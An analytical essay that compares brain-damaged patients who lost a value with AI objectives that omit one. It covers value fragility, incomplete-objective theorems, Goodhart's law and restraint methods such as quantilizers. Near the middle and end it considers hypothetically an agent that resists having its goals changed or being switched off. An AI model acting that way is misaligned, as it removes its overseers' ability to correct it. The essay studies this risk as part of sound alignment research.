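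Early damage does not always prevent a person from learning right from wrong. A man known as JP, born in Louisville in 1912, lost much of both frontal lobes to bleeding probably caused by his very difficult birth. In *Life-long deficits in social adaptation and the frontal lobes*, Benjamin, Schildkrout and colleagues (2022) traced his life to his death at 64 and tracked down a film of the examination of his brain.

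At two and a half, JP wandered as far as a mile from home without any fear of getting lost. His father beat him for it, with no effect. As a teenager he stole cars whose owners had left the key in the ignition. He drove in whatever direction the car was facing until the fuel ran out, then called his parents to pick him up. He once took a young woman out to dinner, and while she was in the restroom he took her purse and went to Alabama. His IQ was around 90 to 105, but he never kept a job for long or lived on his own.

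Yet at 20 JP had an excellent sense of right and wrong in the abstract. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that he may have learned the rules by rote. He read a lot as a boy and remembered the details of his books, so he could learn rules without being bothered by beatings. But the rules had very little effect on his behavior. Although he could say that stealing was wrong, the police arrested him 12 times in about 12 years.

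He also showed affection. He signed one letter home "your loving bad boy" and had a warm relationship with his psychiatrist, Spafford Ackerly, for more than 40 years. None of the 12 arrests involved violence, and Ackerly wrote that the patient never held a grudge or picked a fight.

Boes, Grafft and colleagues (2011), in *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation*, describe a much more frightening boy, BW, whose left vmPFC had formed abnormally before birth, so he had never had an entirely normal one to learn with. His parents noticed nothing wrong until he began to have seizures at four, and the bad behavior started at six. He stole cookies and sold them to other children. At 11 he talked of suicide and went into hospital, where he bargained for a cell phone and an electric scooter. He later said he had never meant to hurt himself. After that he set fire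 to things in his family's church. When his father held him back to protect a sibling, BW waited until the next day, crept up behind his father and hit him on the head with a wrench. His father said BW did it "in cold blood, without any emotion".

BW's moral reasoning was as immature as that of the 1999 patients, and it also centered on avoiding trouble for himself. But when tested, he judged moral wrongs, such as hurting someone, to be worse than breaking rules that are only a matter of custom, as did all of the siblings who took the test. He said the reason not to punch someone in the face was that it would cause pain, though he mentioned detention when asked about breaking a playground swing.

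The cases of JP and BW make the contrast between early and late damage less sharp than it looked in 1999. Both boys learned that some things are wrong, and BW could give a good reason, but they didn't acquire a tendency to act on what they knew. EVR, who was injured at 35, also had trouble acting on what he knew. Early damage seems to lead to worse conduct than late damage, often with poorer moral reasoning, but not to complete ignorance of right and wrong.

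### Growing up without pain

Pain is a teaching signal that almost everyone has from birth. People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a group of rare and usually genetic conditions, are born without it. Small children with these conditions often bite through their tongues and lips, burn themselves and keep walking on broken bones. Some die young, because they take risks that other people learn from pain to avoid or because nobody notices an injury in time.

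As Bain noted, people born without pain still come to see injury as something to avoid. They could learn this from a parent's alarm or from spending weeks in a plaster cast. But wanting to avoid injury doesn't help them notice that there is a stone in their shoe or that their hand is on the stove. So they can have much the same value as everyone else and still be bad at acting on it because they lack information.

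They also learn to care about pain in others. According to *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation*, they feel distress when they see pictures of bodily damage. Danziger and colleagues scanned the patients' brains while the patients watched other people in pain. *Walking a fine line* reports that the front of the insula and part of the cingulate cortex became active, as in people who feel pain normally. Patients who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire had more activity in the vmPFC and the anterior cingulate.

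The scans are weaker evidence than the patients' distress, because the insula and cingulate may respond to anything that seems important. The scans also showed the patients using extra prefrontal areas, and *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* suggests that they may work out what another person is going through instead of drawing on their own experience of pain. That study found that people's brains respond less to pain in others when hypnosis dulls their own. People who have always felt pain may come to rely on it to understand others, whereas people who have never felt it have their whole childhood to find another way.

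This is nearly the opposite of what happened with prefrontal damage. Berthier and colleagues' patients had felt pain normally for years before their brain damage, but they became indifferent to injury despite what they had learned from it. People born without pain never learned from it, yet they still try to look after themselves. This is probably because the two groups lack different things. If Klein or Bain is right about asymbolia, those patients lost the concern for their bodies that pain normally serves, while people born without pain lack only one source of information about what threatens their bodies. So the age at which a person loses something may matter less than whether they can learn the same lesson from another source.

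A child who cannot feel pain can rely instead on a parent's warning about a hot stove, as long as the child understands the warning and cares about getting hurt. A child's responsiveness to other people's approval and distress is much harder to replace, because most of the substitutes a parent might try, such as praise, scolding or an appeal to sympathy, depend on that same responsiveness. This would explain why good parents could help in the first case but not the second, though the studies were not designed to test it.

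### A girl who did well

All of this evidence comes from very few people, and some of them probably appear in more than one study. *Consistency of neuropsychological outcome following damage to prefrontal cortex* (Anderson, Wisnowski and colleagues, 2009) covers every patient in an Iowa registry who had prefrontal damage from roughly the first five years of life, little or no damage elsewhere, and a parent available to interview. Only seven qualified, and two appear to be the man and woman from the 1999 study. Taber-Thomas and his colleagues also recruited from an Iowa registry, so their eight patients may include some of the same people.

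Six of the seven had severe social problems, and none of the three adults could live independently. Anderson and colleagues compared them with seven people with damage outside the frontal lobes since childhood. Five of these needed special education, but none had severe social problems. If the location of the damage made no difference, the chance of all six severe cases being in the prefrontal group would be about 0.2%. The clinician who rated the patients knew what the study was about, which could have exaggerated the contrast. But the parents also rated the same six high in impulsiveness.

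The seventh patient was a nine-year-old girl who had surgery on the right side of her brain at five. She was occasionally aggressive towards her siblings but got on well at school and elsewhere. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the right prefrontal cortex may matter more for social behavior in males and the left in females. She was also the oldest of the seven when the damage occurred, so she had the most time to learn beforehand. Or, at nine, she may still have been too young for the problems to show. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* notes that they sometimes appear only later, when life becomes more demanding.

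Her case is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that the vmPFC is the crucial area, because she had the most severe damage there of the seven patients, although only on the right. Three of the six who did badly had no damage to the vmPFC itself, but they did have damage to the white matter of the prefrontal lobes, which may have cut the vmPFC's connections. The evidence is therefore better for the prefrontal cortex as a whole than for the vmPFC in particular.

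Some of the patients had damage outside the prefrontal cortex as well. Surgeons operating on BW to stop his seizures found abnormal cells in his left amygdala. JP's right hippocampus may have been smaller than normal, though nobody knows since when. Early damage to the vmPFC may also harm other areas, because they may need its input to develop normally. Boes and colleagues raise this possibility partly because two adults with lesions much like BW's had mild problems or none. If they are right, patients with early damage do worse at least partly because more of their brain is abnormal, and missing a signal may not contribute at all.

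Bad parenting is a weaker objection. The 1999 patients and BW had caring parents and well-behaved siblings, although JP's father was harsh, and a clinic blamed "parental mishandling" for JP's behavior years before anyone looked at his brain. But a difficult child does not get the same upbringing as a brother or sister. JP went through a string of schools and two years of reform school, and his classmates often beat him up, so he had little chance to practice being a friend. Some of the immaturity in these patients may come from experience they missed because people avoided them.

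### A teaching signal and what it leaves behind

These cases suggest a distinction between a learned value, which a person has stored and can act on, and the signals that built it. Losing a signal early can leave the value weak or missing, while an adult who loses the same signal may keep the value. For artificial agents too, a faulty reward during training is a different problem from damage after training.

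In the brain, learning values and acting on them are hard to separate because one area can be involved in both. Adults with vmPFC damage keep their moral knowledge but act on it less, so the area still matters after values are learned. It also seems to matter for learning, since Gueguen and colleagues found that adults with damage there could barely learn which symbol earned money for a stranger. Outside the lab, these adults can rely on what they learned about helping people before the damage, whereas someone with damage from infancy would have had to learn all of it with the same handicap. A good test would be to follow adult patients in situations where old lessons are of little use, such as looking after a first child. If the trouble is a missing learning signal, they should do worse there than in relationships they already had.

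There is fairly good evidence that prefrontal damage in the first years of life can lead to worse conduct than similar damage in adulthood. There is much weaker evidence that a lost teaching signal is the reason, because abnormal growth elsewhere in the brain or years of rejection would be expected to have much the same effect. Early losses are not always worse. People born unable to feel pain keep a concern for their bodies that adults with pain asymbolia seem to lose, and adult mice starve after losing neurons that newborn mice can survive without.

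Treatment might help decide between the explanations. If these children are missing a signal, a substitute should help them, as warnings help a child who can't feel pain. The 1999 team proposed training with a different balance of reward and punishment, possibly combined with drugs that act on serotonin or dopamine. The attempts so far have been discouraging. Treatment facilities failed to help the woman who had stolen from her family, and BW got worse after a program that rewarded him for good behavior, though his brain may have been bad at learning from rewards. JP excelled in his lessons at a small private school with individual tutors, but got into trouble again when he returned to a public school.

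## Whether people who lose a value want it back

As children, BW and JP had adults to arrange their treatment. If Yudkowsky is right, we shouldn't expect adults who lose a value to seek treatment themselves. He wrote in *Value is Fragile* that the physical representation of human values won't return once it shatters, because "there will be nothing left to want to bring it back". He rejects the idea that a superintelligence would notice its goals were wrong and rewrite them, because improving values takes a standard of improvement, and the standard people would use exists only in human brains. An agent that wants only paperclips has no reason to see its lack of other values as a fault.

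He is writing about a future in which nobody has those values any more, so studying patients can test only part of the claim, which is whether one person who has lost a value still wants it back. Someone could, because one value can provide a reason to restore another. A man who has lost interest in sex may want it back for the sake of his marriage, or because he remembers the person he used to be and wants to be that person again. Even if he doesn't want it back, his wife may notice the change and take him to a doctor.

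### Patients who never complain

In seven years, Habib's professor never complained or asked his neurologist a question. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* gives the reason for his first visit as a "decrease in interest", but adds that his family and colleagues had noticed the change and that he had no complaint himself. When the neurologist asked, he described the change accurately, saying "I have no go" and that he had to force himself to get up in the morning. He evidently knew what he had lost, but didn't seem troubled by it.

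Other patients Habib describes were much the same. The retired police officer showed no concern about his own condition or his relatives'. The salesman had no complaints or worries about the future, and he was indifferent to visits and presents. Habib uses this indifference to distinguish the condition from depression, in which people tend to brood about what is wrong.

However, silence is weak evidence that these patients didn't want to recover. Someone who never starts a conversation won't bring up his illness, even if he would like to be well. Le Heron and colleagues' patient, whose apathy was milder, gave a half-hearted yes when a doctor asked about taking up the old activities again. Nobody would have known about that faint wish if the doctor hadn't asked. Researchers could learn more by asking more patients directly, and by asking them again if dopamine treatment restores their drive.

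### Watching themselves on video

The orbitofrontal cortex, the underside of the frontal lobes, overlaps with the vmPFC. Damage to it often makes people too familiar with strangers. In *Orbitofrontal Cortex and Social Behavior* (2006), Beer, John and colleagues tested whether patients with this damage know when they have been too familiar. They studied four men whose orbitofrontal cortex had been damaged on both sides between 23 and 42 years earlier, four people with damage to the side of the frontal lobes, and eight healthy people.

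A stranger asked each participant nine questions, some of them intimate, such as when they had last cried in front of another person. Participants could say as little as they liked or skip a question. Judges who didn't know that the study involved brain damage then read the transcripts and rated how appropriate the answers were.

The judges thought the four men revealed more than was appropriate, but the men overrated their own behavior. They knew the rules, since they gave normal answers when asked how much people should tell a stranger. After they watched a video of the conversation, their embarrassment rose more than that of the other groups, but their amusement, fear, anger and disgust did not.

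This suggests that the men still cared about behaving properly but hadn't noticed that they weren't. Other people's reactions had apparently not taught them to notice in more than 20 years, but watching one video had at least some effect. Beer and colleagues concede that the men may simply have disliked seeing themselves on a screen. This is less likely because the other participants also watched themselves, but with four people in each group the result is tentative. The researchers did not ask the men whether they now thought they had said too much, or test whether they said less the next time. They suggest using video to treat such patients.

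### Knowing the rules in frontotemporal dementia

A video might do less for people with the behavioral variant of frontotemporal dementia, a progressive disease that changes personality and conduct before it seriously affects memory. It damages the frontal and temporal lobes over several years, so it is a less precise test than a stroke or an injury, but it affects moral behavior more often than almost any other brain disease. *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy* (2025) gives estimates of antisocial behavior in 37% to 91% of patients. They may steal, hit people, drive dangerously or make unwanted sexual advances. Many also lose empathy.

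In *An Investigation of Moral Judgement in Frontotemporal Dementia*, Mendez, Anderson and Shapira (2005) compared 26 patients with frontotemporal dementia to 26 people with Alzheimer's disease and 26 healthy people. Everyone rated how wrong it was to do 24 things, such as selling someone a defective car or keeping extra change from a shop. The patients with frontotemporal dementia averaged 62 out of a possible 96 points and the healthy people averaged 64, so these patients hadn't forgotten the rules.

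They differed when asked whether they would push a stranger off a bridge to save five people. Fifteen of the 26 said yes, compared with six of the people with Alzheimer's and five of the healthy people. They said they were saving more lives, and none of them expressed any discomfort. Koenigs and colleagues found something similar in patients with vmPFC damage.

Some patients know they are doing wrong when they break the law. *The Unique Predisposition to Criminal Violations in Frontotemporal Dementia* (Mendez, 2010) describes four patients who committed crimes although they still knew moral rules and understood their acts. *Discover* reports a similar case, in which police arrested a man for exposing himself to a neighbor's children. He could describe in detail what he had done and agreed that it was wrong and harmful, but said he hadn't felt he was causing harm at the time.

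In *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, Antoniou, Hausermann and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven patients about moral dilemmas and found that the patients mostly explained their choices in terms of kindness and altruism. One felt good about turning down money so that it could help somebody else. The patients' choices were about as utilitarian as those of healthy people, so they may have been less impaired than the patients Mendez and colleagues tested. They were also talking only about imaginary situations. Still, the interviews are a reason not to assume that patients who behave badly have stopped believing in kindness.

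### An out-of-date picture of themselves

Patients who sincerely describe themselves as kind may be describing how they were before they became ill. In *Self awareness and personality change in dementia* (Rankin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2005), 12 patients with frontotemporal dementia filled in a questionnaire about their own personalities. A close relative of each patient filled it in twice, once about the patient's current personality and once about their personality before the illness.

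On six of the eight traits, the patients' ratings of themselves were closer to their relatives' ratings of their old personality than of their current one. On the other two, the difference was too small to tell which was closer. On a scale where about two-thirds of people score between 40 and 60, the patients rated themselves about 21 points less aloof than their relatives said they were now, but within about a point of how aloof their relatives said they used to be.

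Rankin and colleagues conclude that the patients had stopped updating their picture of themselves. The patients may also have flattered themselves, since they rated themselves about five points warmer than their relatives said they used to be. Either way, a patient who thinks he is as warm as ever has no reason to want his warmth back.

People with Alzheimer's disease judged how emotionally cold they had become more accurately than people with frontotemporal dementia did, although they also gave out-of-date answers about some other traits. Loss of insight is common in both diseases. *Anosognosia in Early- and Late-Onset Dementia and Its Association With Neuropsychiatric Symptoms* (2021) reports that loss of insight was worse in frontotemporal dementia early in the illness, but that the later difference was not statistically significant.

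Patients with frontotemporal dementia can notice a mistake without being embarrassed by it, which may be why they don't revise how they see themselves. In *Mistakes, Too Few to Mention*, Scherling, Zakrzewski and colleagues (2017) had people press one button when an X appeared on a screen, or a different button if a beep followed. Seventeen patients corrected 94% of their errors, not reliably different from the 99% corrected by healthy people. The researchers had excluded anyone who corrected fewer than half of their errors, so patients in general may do worse.

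Healthy people sweated more after an error and often looked embarrassed or amused. The patients did neither, although their faces showed as much anger, disgust and other negative emotion as healthy people's. Scherling and colleagues suggest that everyday mistakes give people a chance to reassess themselves, and that a patient who feels no embarrassment doesn't treat a mistake as important.

If that is right, telling patients about their behavior may not be enough. *Psychological and Cognitive Markers of Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* (2019) reports that patients with this dementia rarely mention symptoms unprompted, and that some remain indifferent when a clinician tells them how their behavior is hurting their families. By contrast, the men in Beer and colleagues' study seemed to lack information more than concern.

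### When a relative seems like a stranger

Relatives usually do notice, and some changes alarm them much more than others. Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, surveyed 248 people, mostly patients' spouses, through online support groups. The patients had frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly destroys muscle control. Participants rated how the patient's symptoms and character had changed and answered four questions about identity, including whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger.

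The average answer to that question, on a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (all the time), was 1.4 for ALS, 2.0 for Alzheimer's and 2.3 for frontotemporal dementia. Participants said all three diseases interfered about equally with daily life, so severity doesn't explain the differences.

Strohminger and Nichols then estimated how much each kind of change contributed, holding the others constant. Moral change, such as becoming less honest, loyal or generous, had a coefficient of 0.73, so a patient whose moral change was one standard deviation greater than another's would typically seem about three-quarters of a standard deviation less like the same person. The coefficient was 0.15 for language problems and close to zero for memory loss.

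The result for memory is less certain than it looks. Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, the coefficient was 0.52 for moral change and 0.28 for memory loss. The memory figure wasn't statistically significant, but 114 patients could have been too few to detect a moderate effect. The same person rated both the patient's morals and the patient's identity, so a resentful husband might have rated his wife poorly on both. In a separate analysis of frontotemporal dementia, the "moral" symptoms included apathy, so some families may have missed the patient's energy as well as the patient's kindness.

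A later study supports the part of the finding about memory, though it isn't a direct replication. *Are spousal carers' perceptions of continuity and discontinuity within the relationship* (2021) reports that patients' memory problems and low mood did not correlate with whether their husbands or wives felt that the relationship had continued.

When people say that someone is no longer the same person, they might mean it literally, or only that the person is very different. *The moral self and moral duties* (2020) argues that similarity can't explain all such judgments, but concedes that its own experiments can't fully separate the two meanings. The distinction hardly matters for repair, because a wife who finds her husband very different can want him back as he was without deciding whether he is literally the same person.

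A patient who has lost concern for others may drive away the people most likely to get him help, as EVR may have done with his two wives. In Strohminger and Nichols's survey, patients whose morals had changed more tended to have worse relationships with the person answering, and the sense that the patient had become someone else statistically explained this link. The survey was done at a single time, so it can't rule out that bad relationships made patients seem like strangers. But *Views on dementia among informal caregivers of people with dementia* (2026) also reports that some caregivers came to dislike patients they saw as "manipulative", "rude" or "selfish".

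### Repair from outside

When something improved, other people had usually started the change. Relatives and hospital staff got the salesman out of bed, doctors gave KD dopamine drugs, and researchers filmed the patients in Beer and colleagues' study and showed them the video. It probably helped that these men still cared how they behaved, but they also needed the video.

There is less evidence that knowing how they used to be leads people to restore a lost value. The professor knew how he had changed and didn't seem to mind, while many patients with frontotemporal dementia think they haven't changed. Such knowledge may still be useful to others, because these patients had also lost drive or insight. Someone who had lost only one pleasure might miss it badly, and the radio announcer at least noticed that Rachmaninov no longer moved him.

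Help from others has limits too. The salesman stopped whatever he was doing as soon as people stopped encouraging him, so their encouragement substituted for his drive without restoring it. Habib notes that prompting sometimes fails altogether. In frontotemporal dementia, a family can want a patient's kindness back for years and have no way to restore it.

Even so, these patients live among people who still have the values they lost, so a daughter can make an appointment even if the patient doesn't want to recover. That protection disappears if an agent that nobody can correct lacks the value. Suppose the agent has no sense of boredom and begins to fill the world with copies of one experience. People might notice the problem as quickly as the professor's family did, but they couldn't do anything about it. The professor never resisted his neurologist's questions, but an agent with plenty of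 drive might work hard to stop anyone from changing its goals.

Repair would then depend on the agent's remaining values, and the patients give little reason to rely on those. Even if the agent had better insight than the patients and understood exactly what its designers had wanted, it might not act on that understanding. The man whom police arrested understood that what he did was harmful, and that didn't stop him.

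## From a missing brain function to a missing term in an objective

Many of the patients who stopped caring about something people normally value still got by, some with a lot of help, and the world around them hardly changed. Whether a powerful AI with one human value missing from its goals would be as tolerable depends on how the parts of value combine and on how strongly the AI optimizes for its goals. A small example with invented numbers illustrates both.

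### Ten goods and a budget of 100

Suppose a planner divides a budget of 100 among ten goods, such as health, friendship, music and knowledge. All ten matter equally, so the best plan gives each 10.

Suppose also that total value is the sum of the square roots of the ten amounts, so each extra unit of a good adds a little less than the one before. The best plan scores 10 × √10, or 31.6. A planner with no music in its objective gives music nothing and the other nine goods 11.1 each. It scores 9 × √11.1, or 30.0, so leaving music out lowers total value by only about 5%.

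Now suppose that value is the geometric mean of the ten amounts, which is the tenth root of their product. The best plan scores 10. The planner that ignores music scores 0, because its plan includes no music, which makes the product zero.

A weaker planner could make the same mistake and do almost no harm. If it moves only a tenth of music's share to the other goods, music gets 9 and the other goods get 10.11 each, so the geometric mean is 9.99.

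| Share taken from music | Sum of square roots | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.62 | 10.00 |
| A tenth | 31.62 | 9.99 |
| Half | 31.48 | 9.80 |
| Nine-tenths | 30.85 | 8.65 |
| 99% | 30.30 | 6.93 |
| All | 30.00 | 0 |

The weaker planner's results alone could hardly show which formula is right, because both give a loss of less than a tenth of a percent. The formulas differ greatly only when the planner takes nearly everything. A person with a brain lesion optimizes weakly, so a patient who copes well without some value is comparable to the case in the second row of the table. Fears about powerful agents concern the case in the last row.

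### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result about objectives with missing parts. In their model, a human cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot's objective mentions only some of them. They assume that:

- The human is always better off with more of any attribute, if nothing else changes.
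- Resources are limited, so at some point getting more of one attribute means having less of another.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall.
- The robot's objective never changes, always rises with the attributes it mentions, and the robot pursues it as far as possible.

They show that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective will be at its minimum. Suppose the robot has finished, but some music is left. The robot could cut music slightly and use the freed resources for something its objective counts. That would raise its score, so it had not finished. This happens even though the objective doesn't penalize music.

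Losing an attribute entirely isn't always a disaster, as the sum of square roots shows, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out when it must be. Let U be the human's utility and C a cost function, with a state of the world possible only if C is zero or less. Their condition is that, for every level of utility u, the set of states with

C ≤ 0 and U ≥ u

is compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worth less than u. If the condition holds, then for any incomplete objective and any u, however low, the human ends up with u or less, as long as the floor of some missing attribute is low enough. They also prove the converse, that this guarantee fails if the condition does.

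Diminishing returns are the main reason to expect the condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the human's sensitivity to an attribute as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the amount of attribute i. This is roughly how much utility the human gets from spending a little more on that attribute. If it shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, the robot keeps buying things that are barely worth having and paying for them with things the human badly wants. (The proof also needs utility and cost to be sums of separate terms for each attribute, and cost to keep rising at some minimum rate.)

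Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The best mix is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, the system pushes each towards 7.1, and if the other two fall to zero, the total is 14.1. In their simulation, total value rose at first, leveled off and then fell quickly, whichever two attributes the objective included.

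### Assumptions that later work has dropped

The floor has to be low enough for the losses to outweigh the gains. In an example from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, value is the sum of happiness and beauty, neither can fall below zero, and an agent maximizes only happiness. The agent ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If the world started with 3 units of each, total value falls from 6 to 4.25. But if it started with 2 of each, total value rises from 4 to 4.25, because beauty could fall by only 2 units while happiness rose by 2.25.

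Neth also objects that the compactness condition rules out any utility function with a lowest possible value, although a world can surely go wrong even if there is a limit to how bad it can get. The geometric mean in the ten-goods example can't fall below zero, so the theorem doesn't cover it, yet the planner that ignores music scores zero.

Neth's replacement, a condition called Actual Balance, is easier to apply to particular values. It holds if some missing attribute is above its floor today, and every possible world with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. An agent that fully optimizes the incomplete objective must then make the world worse. A world without Rachmaninov's preludes could easily be better than today's if it had much less disease, so his music probably fails the test. By most people's values, a world with no conscious beings would be worse than today's whatever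 else it contained, so consciousness passes.

The starting point also matters in the ten-goods example. If half the budget was initially wasted and each good got 5, the planner that ignores music would raise the sum of square roots from 22.4 to 30.0 but lower the geometric mean from 5 to 0.

Another objection came from a reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, who wrote that *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) relies heavily on the assumption that more is always better. That assumption is false for some things people value, such as salt or company. Neth points out that the result about floors requires the assumption only for the robot's objective, not for what the human values. A robot told to maximize something people want in moderation would still strip away whatever its objective leaves out.

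In one part of their work, Cross and colleagues dropped the assumption that something is missing from the agent's objective. Their agent cares about every attribute that people care about, but may trade them off at the wrong rates. For example, an agent that runs a restaurant might value both the number of meals it serves and the satisfaction of its customers. Even if its objective always rises with both, the objective can be highest when the agent serves as many meals as possible and satisfies nobody. They prove that the agent's favorite outcome can be as bad for people as the worst state in which getting more of one attribute would require giving up some of another.

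The ten-goods planner can make this mistake too. Suppose its objective includes all ten goods but adds up the amounts, counting each unit of health as 1.01 and each unit of anything else as 1. A unit of health always adds slightly more to the total, so the planner spends all 100 on health. The sum of square roots falls to 10, much worse than the 30.0 it scored when it ignored music, and the geometric mean is 0. An objective that includes every human value can therefore lead to a worse outcome than one that leaves a value out.

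### Goodhart's law outside ordinary conditions

The planner's mistake is an instance of Goodhart's law. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) gives a famous example. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi paid residents for rat tails to reduce the number of rats. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but people soon saw tailless rats in the city, and some residents had started breeding rats. When the payments stopped, the breeders released their rats and the population surged.

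In Hanoi, people deliberately exploited the measure, but a measure can fail without any cheating. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height is only partly related to skill, so the tallest candidates will usually be worse than their height suggests, but the team will still be better than one chosen at random.

The argument for value fragility that Carlsmith discussed relies on a more dangerous form, extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes a measure so far that it no longer tracks the goal. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 meters, needed leg braces to walk. A coach who had only picked players from ordinary school teams would have had no warning that height could become a handicap. *Embedded Agency* argues more generally that weak optimization may reveal no problem, and that one can then appear suddenly as optimization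 gets stronger.

How bad the failure gets depends on how large the errors in the measure can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a simple model,

M = G + ξ

where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the error. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves with the same spread around zero, an option that scores 4 on the measure will on average be worth 2. It is worse than it looks but still good. Very large errors are more common if they follow a power law, as the sizes of earthquakes roughly do. If the error has a thicker tail than the goal, then among the top-scoring options, a higher score actually goes with a lower value.

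Whether slightly wrong values are dangerous depends partly on how far they can diverge from the right ones in very strange states of the world. If the two never differed by more than some small amount in any state, optimizing the wrong values would lose at most twice that amount compared with optimizing the right ones. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* accepts that such a guarantee would rule out the worst cases, but doubts that anyone could provide it for every possible state. Studying patients can't help much here, because we observe them only in fairly ordinary situations.

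*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that Goodhart's law holds in practice across a wide range of environments in which agents learn from rewards. It also describes Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result cautiously, as showing that an incomplete objective can be arbitrarily bad in some cases.

### How a lesion differs from a specification error

A lesion often weakens a value without removing it, while an engineer who forgets a value gives it no weight. Lockwood and colleagues' patients still did some work for a stranger. Because of this difference, the lesion evidence makes values look sturdier than they may be. If the planner that adds square roots gives music a tenth of its proper weight instead of none, music gets 0.11 units of the budget and the geometric mean is 7.0 instead of 0. Specification errors can also distort an objective, as when the planner overrated health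 by 1%, and the patients show no obvious counterpart to that.

The difference in power biases the comparison in the same direction, probably by much more. If 1,000 people each controlled a thousandth of the budget and one of them stopped caring about music, the amount of music would fall by a thousandth. Patients with severe apathy barely use even the power they have. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network. It falls over and lies there, harmless because it can't do anything. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal would be far more dangerous, since it could rearrange the world to suit that goal. Habib's professor, who sat motionless until someone spoke to him, was harmless for much the same reason as the untrained robot.

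A missing value also looks less harmful in patients because other people can make up for what a patient neglects and arrange treatment. They couldn't restrain an agent more powerful than all of them, but an AI that people can still correct would have some of the protection that patients have. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a human who keeps revising a robot's objective can be sure of improvement, at least for a while. The proof assumes that the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for the human to react, and doesn't prevent the revisions. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that the human would also have to know which attributes currently matter most, which is much of what makes writing an objective hard.

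They also suggest a remedy in which the robot leaves everything missing from its objective exactly as it was. The same reviewer pointed out that if the missing attribute were the height of a growing tree, the robot would have to keep cutting it. Families instead protect patients by noticing particular problems and dealing with them, often without being able to say in advance what to watch for.

Old habits are another reason patients may do better than an agent missing the same value. EVR had 35 years to learn how to treat people before his operation, but an agent that never learned a value has no habits based on it. People with prefrontal damage from infancy are more like such an agent, and they tend to behave worse than people whose damage came in adulthood.

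Some AI systems have something like old habits. Developers first train language models to predict text, mostly written by people, and later train them with rewards. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often keep a model close to its earlier state during this later training. If a model picked up some honesty from human writing, the model may keep that honesty even when the rewards don't depend on it. Comparing such a model to an adult patient is less misleading.

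Collateral damage biases the comparison the other way, at least for how badly a single life goes. A stroke or tumor operation destroys tissue regardless of its function, so a patient who loses a value often loses other abilities too, as EVR did. An agent with a specification error could have excellent judgment and memory, and if it ran only its own small affairs, it might do better than EVR did. But those abilities would also make it better at getting what it wanted at other people's expense.

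These biases make harmless patients weaker evidence than patients who do harm. Someone who is harmless after losing a value may be harmless for many other reasons, so the case reveals little about a powerful agent. A patient who does serious harm despite attentive parents and little power is more worrying. BW, the boy who attacked his father, is one such case, though his brain had more than one abnormality.

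### Whether real agents will push that hard

Carlsmith defines value fragility as a claim about intense optimization, and real agents may never optimize that intensely. If they don't, a slightly wrong goal might be safe in practice even if the claim is true.

Marklund and colleagues provide some support for this reply. They model an agent that chooses among plans by maximizing

λ × (expected score) − (distance from a baseline)

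The score comes from the agent's imperfect objective. The baseline is a mix of the best plans someone could choose without knowing anything about the particular world or what people in it want. The number λ is the pressure to optimize. When it is close to zero, the agent sticks to the baseline, and when it is huge, the agent only maximizes its score. They prove that even if an objective can carry very little information about what people want, there is some objective and some λ for which the agent does better than the baseline. This result, which they call Goldilocks' law, requires that some baseline plans sometimes turn out better than others. The proof doesn't show a developer which λ is safe, however.

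Marklund and colleagues also point out that developers often stop training early and then freeze the system, so it isn't explicitly maximizing anything when people use it. They leave open whether such a system might still behave as if it were, as some researchers worry.

Some proposals would build restraint into the agent. Cross and colleagues favor designs such as quantilizers, which pick an action from a top fraction, say the best 10%, instead of always taking the best. This makes the agent less likely to choose the one bizarre plan that exploits a flaw in its objective. Neth discusses a simpler policy of "chill optimization", in which people let the agent pursue its objective until things start getting worse, then switch it off and write a better objective. This works only if people notice the decline in time and the agent lets them switch it off.

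It could be difficult to notice the loss in time. In the ten-goods example, the geometric mean is still 9.80 when half of the music has gone and 8.65 when nine-tenths has gone, so anyone watching the overall score would get a strong warning only near the end. With other goods, serious harm comes much sooner. A person can donate a tenth of their blood with little harm, but losing half of it would usually kill them. How hard an agent can safely optimize therefore depends on which value its objective omits, and the designers may not know that it omits any.

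Staying close to a baseline doesn't guarantee good results either. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes an earlier result about rewards with thick tails, where extreme scores are relatively common. With such rewards, there is always some way of acting that gets an enormous score and only a small penalty for straying from the baseline, but has little real value.

In 2020 another NeurIPS reviewer argued that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model was irrelevant because AI systems could do only narrow tasks. General-purpose agents have made that objection much weaker. But an agent that can do many tasks won't necessarily push the world to an extreme, and John and colleagues observe that Goodhart-like failures are often only partial because something else in the system restrains them. The pressure remains, so the outcome depends on whether the restraint lasts.

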